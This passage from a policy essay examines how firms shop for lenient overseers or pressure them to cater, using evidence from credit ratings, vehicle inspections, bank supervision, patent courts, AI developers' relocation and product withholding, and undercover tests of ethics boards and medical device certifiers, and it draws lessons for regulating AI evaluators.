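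If issuers only shop for ratings among honest agencies, CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should do better than those rated AAA by only one, because both agencies had to be satisfied. Among 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, the AAA slices with two ratings defaulted more often, even though investors had accepted lower returns on them.

This comparison isn't conclusive, since banks might have sought two ratings for deals that were riskier to begin with. Stronger evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' detailed assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. In a common model, these differences were enough to change the size of the AAA slice by about 10%. Yet the agencies almost always approved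 AAA slices of the same size.

They did so by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's assumptions supported an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved a slice 7% larger than its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's approved a slice about 3.5% larger than its own model allowed.

S&P and Moody's did not discuss their ratings with each other, but a bank could tell one agency what the other was likely to approve. It could also threaten to drop an agency from the deal, or hide an unwanted rating by paying a small fee to end the contract. Eric Kolchinsky, who had led a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis about refusing one particularly questionable deal. The bank brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

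The agencies later downgraded CDOs with larger adjustments more than others. If the adjustments had reflected good information that the models left out, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the rest. S&P also made larger downgrades to deals it had originally thought riskier than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have gone back to their first opinions after the deals were sold, which fits catering much better than shopping.

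Investors who insisted on both ratings were in effect using a conjunctive rule. It gave them little protection because each agency moved towards the other's view where that view was more lenient. In the models of honest overseers, shared mistakes come from shared training or shared tests, but these agencies first made quite different assessments and then converged under commercial pressure. An AI regulator could make such convergence harder by collecting each evaluator's assumptions and verdict before the developer or the other evaluators see them.

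In a student thesis that repeated the analysis on CDOs issued after the crisis, Owlett (2016) found the opposite, that CDOs with two ratings had fewer downgrades. Many more CDOs had only one rating, and the two agencies disagreed less often when both rated the same CDO. Owlett suspects that issuers had begun shopping for ratings through informal conversations, where an agency can signal its view without giving a publishable rating.

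Competition seems to have improved some other ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that competition weakens the tendency to inflate ratings of governments. Griffin and colleagues also cite research by Xia, who found that S&P's company ratings improved when they faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. This is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's result, because Fitch, the rival in their study, competed for issuers' business. A rival that investors pay has no reason to please issuers and may reveal when another agency's ratings are too high.

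### Ignoring the most favourable rating

Basel II, the international bank capital standard published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 2004, bars banks from relying on the best of several ratings. A bank needs less capital to back a loan to a highly rated borrower. If the borrower has two ratings that call for different amounts of capital, the bank must use the worse one. If the borrower has three or more, the bank takes the two best and uses the worse of those. The bank must also use its chosen agencies consistently and can't pick among them loan by loan.

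For any cutoff, this is a threshold rule whose strictness depends on how many ratings the borrower has. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which each overseer independently approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones.

| Ratings obtained | Approvals needed | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Two | 2 | 4% | 81% |
| Three | 2 | 10% | 97% |
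| Five | 2 | 26% | almost 100% |

The rule is strict for a borrower with exactly two ratings, but the borrower can choose a different number. A borrower with one good rating has nothing to gain from a second, because a worse rating would count against it and a better one would be ignored. A borrower with two ratings that disagree has good reason to buy a third, since it might help and can't hurt. With five ratings, the rule lets through more unsafe cases than a single overseer would. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the number of reviews in advance and counting all of them, including any the applicant would rather hide.

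Griffin and colleagues cite Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), who found some evidence of ratings shopping among company bonds near the investment-grade boundary. Many investors are allowed to hold only bonds above that boundary, so one more rating is especially valuable there. This is indirect evidence about the Basel rule, but it suggests that issuers seek extra ratings where those ratings can make a difference.

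Requiring every rater to approve can't do much about catering, where agencies loosen their ratings to please issuers. Among CDO slices that both Moody's and S&P rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value had the top rating from both, so using only the lower rating would have changed almost nothing.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

Vehicle inspections give clearer evidence on competition, because inspectors perform the same test millions of times. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licensed the stations and fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. Most also repaired cars, and a regular customer could be worth far more than the $11 or $27 fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the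 next year.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the chance that a car would pass by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, about one failure in a hundred became a pass. The effect was larger for the first nearby competitor, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six.

Because areas with more stations might have had cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also checked several groups in which competition should have had different effects.

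Some stations tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a utility, so they had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change stations when they had alternatives, and competition had no clear effect on their cars' results either.

The most convincing check compares cars on which cheating was easier with cars on which it was harder. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has monitored its own emissions for long enough. The test allowed two unset indicators for cars from 2000 or earlier but only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older ones. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of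 the newer ones. Cleaner cars or better repairs would not easily explain that pattern.

New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers, couldn't offer a lower price, and often closed within two years. Griffin and colleagues mention a similar finding by Kisgen and Strahan (2010), that the credit rating agency DBRS gave more optimistic ratings before regulators had officially accepted it. A government that licenses new AI evaluators to increase competition should therefore watch them closely, at least until they have enough work to be able to refuse a client.

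Fixing the fee did not prevent leniency in New York. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors also received a fixed fee, but the factories couldn't choose them. When customers can choose and every inspector charges the same, a lenient result is one of the few things an inspector can offer to attract them. Enforcement didn't prevent leniency in New York either, although the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

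Bennett and colleagues infer leniency from pass rates. They did not retest the cars, so they can't identify which passes were false. Their results also don't mean that a single inspector would be honest. They cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than the effect of one extra competitor. A station with no rival within two blocks could also still lose customers to one a mile away.

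## Studies of firms choosing among states, courts and regulators

A driver in New York could find a more lenient inspector a few blocks away. A company that wants a more lenient government has to change its legal home, its licence or where it operates, or stop selling where it dislikes the rules. Which of these helps depends on what the rules apply to.

A rule about where a firm is chartered or carries out an activity is disjunctive, because the firm needs only one place to accept it and can move there. A rule about what anyone may sell in a place is conjunctive for a firm that wants to sell everywhere. Suppose the five risk limits in the earlier example belonged to countries instead of evaluators. If each country's limit covers only developers based there, a developer can settle in the country with the loosest limit and sell in all five. If each limit covers sales, a single version sold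 in all five countries must meet the strictest limit. The developer can avoid that limit by not selling in the country that set it, so that country's influence depends on how much its customers are worth to the developer.

Changing a charter may take only paperwork, but a firm with a factory may put up with a strict government for decades because moving is hard. A market's rules can also let firms choose who certifies them. The EU, for example, admits a device certified by any of its notified bodies.

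### The Delaware debate

American corporate law is close to a pure location rule. The state where a company incorporates governs relations between its managers and shareholders, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated in Delaware. The following year William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. Managers decide where to incorporate, and Delaware earns taxes and fees from the companies it attracts, so it has a reason to favour managers at shareholders' expense. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

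Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would struggle to raise money, and a rival could buy them cheaply and dismiss the managers, so managers who wanted to keep their jobs would choose laws that investors liked. In 1985 Roberta Romano added evidence that share prices tended to rise when companies announced that they would reincorporate in another state. But she also found that companies often did this shortly before a share offering or a series of acquisitions, and some of the rise may have been a response to those plans.

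Later researchers compared companies' market value with the value of their assets. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage held only for small companies and disappeared after 1996. These results fit poorly with Cary's argument, which implies that Delaware companies should have been worth less, but they don't show a lasting benefit either. And if competition had led every state to loosen its rules to keep companies at home, comparing Delaware with the rest would not reveal it.

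States may not compete much for incorporations, since most public companies incorporated outside Delaware are incorporated in the state where they have their headquarters. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. In a later review of the research, Romano notes that other countries also divide corporate law among states or provinces, but none has an equivalent of Delaware.

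Delaware does respond when companies leave, though. Tesla moved its charter to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies left or considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. This seems to fit Cary's account better than Winter's, unless lawsuits under the old rules cost shareholders more than the rules saved them by preventing bad deals.

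If Winter's argument works, it is because the people at risk also set the share price. Like Lerner and Tirole's model, it leaves out bystanders, who would have no influence through the share price over where an AI developer incorporated.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banks in the United States can choose between a state and a national charter, and the charter determines who supervises them. Comparing banks under different supervisors would prove little, because weak banks might seek out lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem.

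A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After the Riegle Act of 1994, the two took turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Both applied the same rules and rated banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (most troubled). Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the ratings the same bank received from state and federal examiners. This comes close to observing the opinion a different overseer would have given, which Lennox had to estimate for auditors.

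The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 and excluded some of the largest, and staff shortages sometimes shifted the dates. But the results hardly changed when Agarwal and colleagues controlled for each bank's size, profits and capital. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) also relied on the rotation in *Supervising Failing Banks*, a study of the 2008 crisis, after checking that it had assigned examiners more or less at random.

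Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in their ratings of management quality, where they have the most room for judgment. After a federal examination, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, which probably made the measured difference between the two supervisors smaller than the real one.

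Strictness seems to have been useful. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid they received in the crisis. A bank whose gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, and that these results don't prove cause and effect. A weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures.

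The local economy explains much of the leniency. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50% wider. States that spent more on training examiners were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of corruption, and the states whose examiners most often moved on to jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter. This leniency did not depend on banks shopping for a supervisor. An overseer can be lenient because a refusal would hurt it too, and the same could happen to a government whose region depends on one large AI developer.

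Before the rotation began, many banks had faced both supervisors every year. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter one prevailed under joint supervision, since a bank had to satisfy both. When the supervisors began taking turns, state banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans), and the state banks held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. This is some of the best evidence of what happens when a nearly conjunctive arrangement loosens, although it concerns the supervision of existing banks, not decisions to let a product onto the market.

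### Banks that changed their supervisor

The rotation shows how much supervisors differed, and a bank could also change supervisors by changing its charter. Rosen (2005) counted 2,298 changes of main federal or state regulator over about 27 years and found that 10.8% of banks changed at least once. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that ratings improved after banks changed charter.

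To rule out the possibility that banks switched when they were about to improve, Rezende used differences in the fees that authorities charge, which give a bank a reason to switch that should have little to do with its health. Ratings improved substantially whether banks moved to a state or a national charter, so more lenient state examiners alone don't explain the improvement. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Rezende concludes that regulators may have competed for banks by rating newcomers more generously than similar banks they already supervised.

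Regulators could also compete for banks through their rules. In Senate testimony, the law professor McCoy (2009) described how two federal agencies exempted their banks from state laws against abusive lending. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated thrifts, did so in 1996. The exemption mattered little until 1999, when North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against such lending. By the end of 2005, 29 more states had followed. National banks wanted the same exemption, and their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), granted it in 2004. Both agencies got almost all their funding from fees paid by the banks they regulated, and the OCC knew that its banks could become thrifts if it refused. The bills in Congress that would override state AI laws would also free companies from the strictest states' rules, but Congress doesn't depend on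 fees from those companies.

Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, changed regulators in March 2007. Until then, the OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Countrywide had applied in December 2006 to move to the OTS. It said publicly that it wanted a single regulator that specialised in housing.

The FCIC, the official inquiry into the financial crisis, obtained internal documents that gave other reasons, and *All In*, a chapter of its report, quotes several. One briefing paper called the OTS less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and said many people considered it less sophisticated. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, worried about "pay option" loans, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. He told colleagues that "the Fed is now troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". The OTS had been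 advertising its advantages to lenders since it got a new director, and McCoy cites reports that it promised to be a "less antagonistic" regulator.

The documents are good evidence of why Countrywide moved but weaker evidence that the move caused its losses, because Countrywide had made many of its riskiest loans before March 2007, under its previous regulators. The possibility of switching regulators may have done more harm than Countrywide's move itself. According to the FCIC, OTS opposition helped delay joint guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year, and some Federal Reserve officials feared that strict rules would put the banks they supervised at a disadvantage.

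Smaller banks used the same escape. CJR's *Solid Post Reporting on Regulation* (2009) describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found at least 30 banks had avoided federal action by switching to state charters. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress restricted this. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains how the restriction works:

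- A bank may not switch between state and federal charters while it is subject to a formal enforcement order, or to a less formal agreement with its regulator about a significant problem.
- An exception is possible if the new regulator sends the old one a plan for fixing the problem and agrees to carry it out. The old regulator has 30 days to object, and an objection stops the move.
- A bank that wants to switch must send its current regulator a copy of the application. The current regulator must then warn the new one about any investigation likely to end in an order soon.
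- If the move goes ahead, the new regulator keeps the bank's existing rating and any unfinished corrective programme.

For a bank in trouble, the first two provisions turn a choice between regulators into a requirement to satisfy both. The warning about investigations deals with banks that try to leave before an order arrives, a gap that the disclosure rules for companies changing auditors left open. The warning only informs the new regulator and doesn't block the move. Healthy banks can still switch freely. Congress dealt with the route Countrywide took, from one federal charter to another, by abolishing the OTS and giving the OCC charge of federal thrifts.

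An AI law could copy most of this by letting a developer change evaluators only after the old evaluator has passed its unresolved findings to the new one.

### Courts that wanted patent cases

Some judges have competed for cases even though they don't earn fees from litigants. Until 2017, patent owners could choose almost any federal district in which to sue a company that sold a product across the United States. The Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology company, rose from outside the top ten districts for patent cases in 2003 to first place in 2007. Reilly and Klerman report that it received more than a quarter of all patent suits in 2014 and almost half in early 2015.

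They attribute this to judges who wanted prestige and local business and adjusted procedure to favour patent owners. The judges had wide discretion over which judge heard a case, how much evidence each side had to hand over, and whether a case could move to another district or end before trial. Only a few judges need to behave this way to affect the whole country, because plaintiffs will bring their cases to them.

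Reilly and Klerman object only to some kinds of competition between courts. When two companies sign a contract, they often agree in advance which court will settle disputes, and neither will accept a court that favours the other. New York has attracted such cases by offering expert judges and efficient procedures. But a patent defendant has no say in where the plaintiff sues. Reilly and Klerman accept that competition for corporate charters might produce good law for the reason Winter gave, but they see no comparable reason for plaintiffs to want a fair court.

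In 2017, the Supreme Court's *TC Heartland* decision restricted where plaintiffs could file patent suits, mainly to districts where the defendant is incorporated or has an established place of business. Eastern Texas's share of suits then fell from more than 40% to about 10%, according to *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020), a post on Patent Progress, a blog that campaigns against abusive patent suits. Earlier reforms that didn't restrict the choice of court had less effect. Love and Yoon (2017), in *Predictably Expensive*, found that judges in eastern Texas had used their discretion to weaken those reforms.

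But the competition moved to the Western District of Texas, where many technology companies have offices in Austin. Plaintiffs could pick a particular judge in the district by filing in the small city of Waco, and Reilly later reported that this judge was hearing 20% of the country's patent cases. In July 2022 the district's chief judge began assigning Waco's new patent cases at random among a dozen judges, and filings there fell.

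### Competition over pollution rules

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz challenged a frequent argument for national pollution laws, that without them states competing for factories would race to the bottom and all end up worse off. He argued that a state accepting more pollution in return for jobs may be making a reasonable trade, since its own residents get both. If Congress forbids states to compete over pollution, they can still compete by cutting taxes or weakening protections for workers. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, treats pollution that drifts across state borders as a separate problem, because the people who breathe it don't vote where the factory is.

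Engel objected that little evidence supported the case for harmless competition, but later tests have not found much of a race. Konisky examined whether states changed their enforcement in response to their economic competitors, and whether the states that should feel the most pressure responded more. There was modest evidence that states with small economies responded more, but no such evidence for other characteristics that should have mattered, such as how easily a state's industries could move. These results should be read with caution because federal law already set minimum standards, which limited the states' room to race, and because a factory is much harder to move than a bank charter or a lawsuit.

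### What AI developers have done

Warnings that AI rules will drive developers away are common. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that SB 1047, a California bill on safety measures for the largest models, would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced it, replied that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so a company could not avoid the rules just by moving. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe whether developers would have left.

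The clearest evidence of developers moving their training comes from export controls, not safety rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia chips, and taken the results home. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. The American rules at the time restricted sales of advanced chips to China but generally didn't stop Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. These cases show that developers can move training quickly when the gain is large enough. A safety rule would probably give them less reason to move, because complying with a safety test may be a much smaller burden than doing without the best chips.

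Where a model is trained also matters under copyright law. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there. The case doesn't show that Stability AI chose the location for legal reasons. The EU's AI Act is meant to remove the incentive to train where copyright law is weaker. It requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.

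Developers have also used their legal location to influence who regulates them. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority could act against ChatGPT on its own, because OpenAI had no main base in the EU. From February 2024, OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, so that Ireland's regulator would take the lead under EU privacy law. Other national regulators can still object to the Irish regulator's decisions, and OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open a Dublin office. In 2025, in a dispute mainly about charity law, OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to oppose its corporate restructuring. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state as a last resort. OpenAI denied having such plans, and the eventual agreement included a commitment to stay.

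Keeping a product out of a market has been a more common response than moving, particularly in Europe.

| Company and year | Product held back | Main legal issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy, after an order from the privacy authority | Privacy | Returned after about a month with changes |
| Google, 2023 | The Bard chatbot in the EU | Privacy | Launched about two months after its wide release elsewhere |
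| Apple, 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | Competition | Arrived in spring 2025 |
| Meta, 2024 | Llama models that process images | Privacy and uncertainty about the rules | The licence excluded users based in the EU |

None of these products faced a compulsory safety test, so the cases are weak evidence of how developers would respond to one. But they fit the distinction between the two kinds of rule. Apple and Google couldn't have sold in Europe on easier terms by moving their headquarters, whereas delaying gave them time to negotiate or adapt, though they lost some sales. Companies probably relocate for legal reasons more often than this comparison suggests, because customers notice a missing product, while a company can put a subsidiary or a training run abroad without explaining why.

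Withholding a product from a country also protects that country less when the product is a set of files. Meta's licence barred Europeans from using its image-processing models, but people elsewhere could still download them and use them online in ways that affected Europe.

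## Undercover tests and failures in medical certification

Undercover testers know the right decision from the start because they invent the application and its faults. Researchers studying disagreements between a bank's two supervisors could only infer later which one had been right. Testers can also submit the same bad application to several overseers to see whether at least one approves it, which is all an applicant needs under a disjunctive rule.

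### One protocol, three ethics boards

In the United States, a company that wants to test a medical device on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Most boards used to be at universities, but companies can now choose among independent ones. In 2008 and 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested three independent boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports the results.

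GAO's investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The investigators deliberately kept the trial plan vague and mentioned animal tests in it without giving results.

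Two of the boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal results, and the other the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. When GAO contacted them afterwards, an employee of the first board called the plan "awful" and "a piece of junk". A member of the second called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. The third board asked for simpler language in the consent form, decided that the device was "probably very safe", and approved the trial unanimously. A rule requiring two of the three boards to approve would have stopped the trial, but the law required only one.

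The third board's worst mistake was to believe a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board could have checked the claim in a public database. A trial of a significant-risk device normally needs permission from both the FDA and a board, but by accepting the claim, the board let the company skip the FDA's. A conjunctive arrangement is therefore weaker than it looks if one overseer decides whether the other gets involved.

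All three boards missed the forged licence and the invented career. The fake researcher might have got past all of them with a better-written plan, so requiring unanimity would not have fixed that weakness.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the third board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast admitted weaknesses in its system and promised reforms, but the FDA sent it a warning letter in April 2009 and it soon closed. GAO had also registered an imaginary ethics board with the health department, which had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month. Department officials said that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more resources. In 2023, GAO reported that the United States had about 2,300 boards and that one federal agency aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year.

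GAO deliberately picked boards that required little initial paperwork, as a real shopper might, so the result doesn't mean that a third of boards are this careless. Even if GAO had drawn the three boards at random, one approval would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### A hip implant with known faults

In the EU, a high-risk implant can carry the CE mark and go on sale once any notified body has certified it. In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip modelled on one that its maker had recalled in 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the hip's dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body.

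The reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies. EPHA, a European public health group, reports in *New scandal over Medical Devices* (2012) that four raised concerns about the implant and three were happy to approve it straight away, but these were mostly responses to a sales enquiry. The BMJ's editor, Godlee, explains in *Undercover action* (2012) that the reporters eventually submitted the dossier to one body, which accepted the design and said it would approve the device after seeing manufacturing documents and visiting the factory. The fake hip could not have passed an honest visit because there was no factory, but a real manufacturer with the same dangerous design would have had one to show.

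If every body that raised concerns had refused approval, the choice of rule would have made a large difference. If a regulator had drawn three of the 14 bodies at random, at least one would have refused 67% of the time, which would have blocked the hip under a conjunctive rule. All three would have refused only 1% of the time, so under a disjunctive rule the manufacturer would almost always have received the one approval it needed.

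The meetings also showed that notified bodies competed by advertising their prices, speed and success rates. Their quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the manufacturer's side and not the patients', although ITC later said that it followed the law. In Seoul, ITC's Asian partner gave the reporters a sales pitch that Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes as an offer to more or less guarantee access to Europe. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one body varied its fee according to whether the device passed, which is the payment arrangement that tempts raters to lie in Bolton and colleagues' model.

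### The fruit net

Two years later, the Dutch television programme *Radar* presented netting from a mandarin bag as a mesh for supporting weakened pelvic tissue. Its journalist Jet Schouten and an Oxford professor wrote in a dossier that one in three women would suffer serious, permanent injuries. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Under the skin of ICIJ’s Implant Files* (2018), Schouten says that none of the notified bodies questioned this figure or wanted to see the product. Schouten also haggled with them by saying a competitor had offered a better price.

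One of them, TÜV Austria, disputes much of this. The Wisbech Standard reports that its officials could foresee "no problem" with a CE mark for the net. But in its *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014), the company says it gave the journalists a list of 14 objections at the same meeting, including a missing risk analysis and an inadequate clinical evaluation. It also says it asked for a sample several times, that certification would have required a factory audit and a specialist's review, and that the process never began. The list is visible in the broadcast for about 20 seconds. Another body, BSI, told *Radar* that the programme had filmed it at a training course and edited the footage misleadingly.

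The fruit net never got a certificate, so it is weaker evidence than the GAO test, in which a board approved the trial. Still, TÜV Austria's expert described its objections as mostly formal, and a manufacturer can supply missing paperwork without making the product safer.

The expert had also said that only one product file in 250 failed. TÜV Austria explains that manufacturers normally correct faults until they pass, and that the one failure came from a company that gave up. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of leniency on its own, because an overseer could refuse almost nobody whether it makes applicants fix dangerous faults or only their paperwork.

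The day after the first broadcast, a member of the Dutch parliament asked the health minister, Edith Schippers, to add a national test for devices that already had a European certificate. According to Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, Schippers agreed that the system had failed but said that an extra test would not be accepted at the European level. So mutual recognition also stops a worried country from adding its own veto.

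### The PIP breast implants

The undercover products never reached a patient, but hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, but it filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

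TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times in ten years, always with notice, and staff hid evidence of the fraud before the inspectors arrived. There is no sign that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient. A second notified body that announced its visits and read the same documents would probably have missed the fraud too, so the case mainly supports better inspections.

Courts disagreed about whether the women could claim compensation from TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to do whatever was necessary to find out. The court left national law to decide when patients could sue. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's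 claim, but in 2020 it held in another case that patients could in principle sue a notified body for failing in its duties. In France, a court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found the company negligent.

The prospect of liability gives a certifier a reason to be strict even when its clients want leniency. In this case, it took more than a decade to establish whether the certifier was liable, and the answer depended on the country, so the prospect of liability can't have deterred it much at the time.

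In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the BMJ (2012) listed PIP's implant among devices that the EU had approved and the FDA had rejected, along with a metal hip that its maker later recalled. PIP's American application was for implants filled with salt water, so the FDA had not detected the silicone fraud, but it had inspected the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing. The FDA's rejection protected only American patients. The BMJ's list is one-sided evidence for a stricter system, because it leaves out good devices that Americans got late or never.

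### Making earlier reviews visible

US regulators had considered a rule against shopping among ethics boards years before GAO's test. In 1998, the health department's inspector general reported a few cases in which companies or researchers who disliked one board's response had moved to another without telling the new board about the first. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the FDA asked for public comments on whether to require them to tell each board about any earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in a 2006 notice with the same title, because the comments had persuaded it that such shopping either did not happen or was not enough of a problem to justify a rule.

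The people who commented were not well placed to know how many companies go shopping for approval, since a board hears of earlier refusals only if somebody mentions them. The undercover tests show that shopping could work, but they don't measure how common it is, because the applicants were investigators and journalists who had set out to find a weak overseer.

GAO also attracted real companies when it advertised its fictitious ethics board with the slogan "Fast Approval!" and promised to be flexible. Five companies enquired, and a sixth submitted a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The board was little more than a website and a mailbox, so these companies can't have checked it very carefully. But an honest company may also want a quick review, particularly if it needs many boards to approve the same trial, and nothing suggests that a board had already refused any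 of the six.

A disclosure rule has to cover withdrawals as well as refusals. In GAO's test, the investigators withdrew only after the two strict boards had rejected the first version of the plan, but a company that withdrew before a board decided would have no refusal to report. People willing to forge a medical licence would presumably lie about earlier reviews, so it is safer to have the overseers report those reviews.

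Under Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a manufacturer may still choose its notified body but may not apply to a second one for the same assessment at the same time. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, the notified body must tell all the others. The manufacturer must also disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals when it applies elsewhere. The Swiss government's *Involvement of a designated body* contains similar rules.

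The older directive already required manufacturers to declare that they had not applied to another body, and Mesh Medical Device News Desk says that taking the fake hip to 14 notified bodies was itself illegal. Notified bodies already had to tell each other about refusals, too. The main addition was the reporting of withdrawals, which closes a gap that companies can use in auditing when they dismiss an auditor just before a bad opinion.

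A manufacturer could still learn what a notified body thinks before formally applying. The EU guidance in *Medical Devices* is meant to prevent this. It forbids notified bodies to review clinical data before an application and treats everything after the application as part of the assessment. But a price quote or a friendly conversation leaves no assessment record. The shared database, Eudamed, also came years late, and its certificate section became compulsory only in May 2026.

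None of these rules makes a refusal final, because an applicant may return with new evidence. The Guardian's *Faulty pacemaker raises concerns over medical device testing* (2018) describes Nanostim, a tiny pacemaker that a German body refused because its maker had tested it only in sheep. A year later, BSI approved it on the basis of a new three-month trial in 33 patients, one of whom had died while the device was being implanted. Doctors later reported 34 premature battery failures among 1,423 patients. A second overseer can better judge whether 33 patients are enough if it knows why the first one refused.

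The regulation also lets a manufacturer go straight to the notified body it thinks most lenient. More radical changes were dropped during the negotiations. Bowers and Cohen (2018) blame this on misleading claims by industry lobbyists in *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants*.

### Fewer certifiers and longer waits

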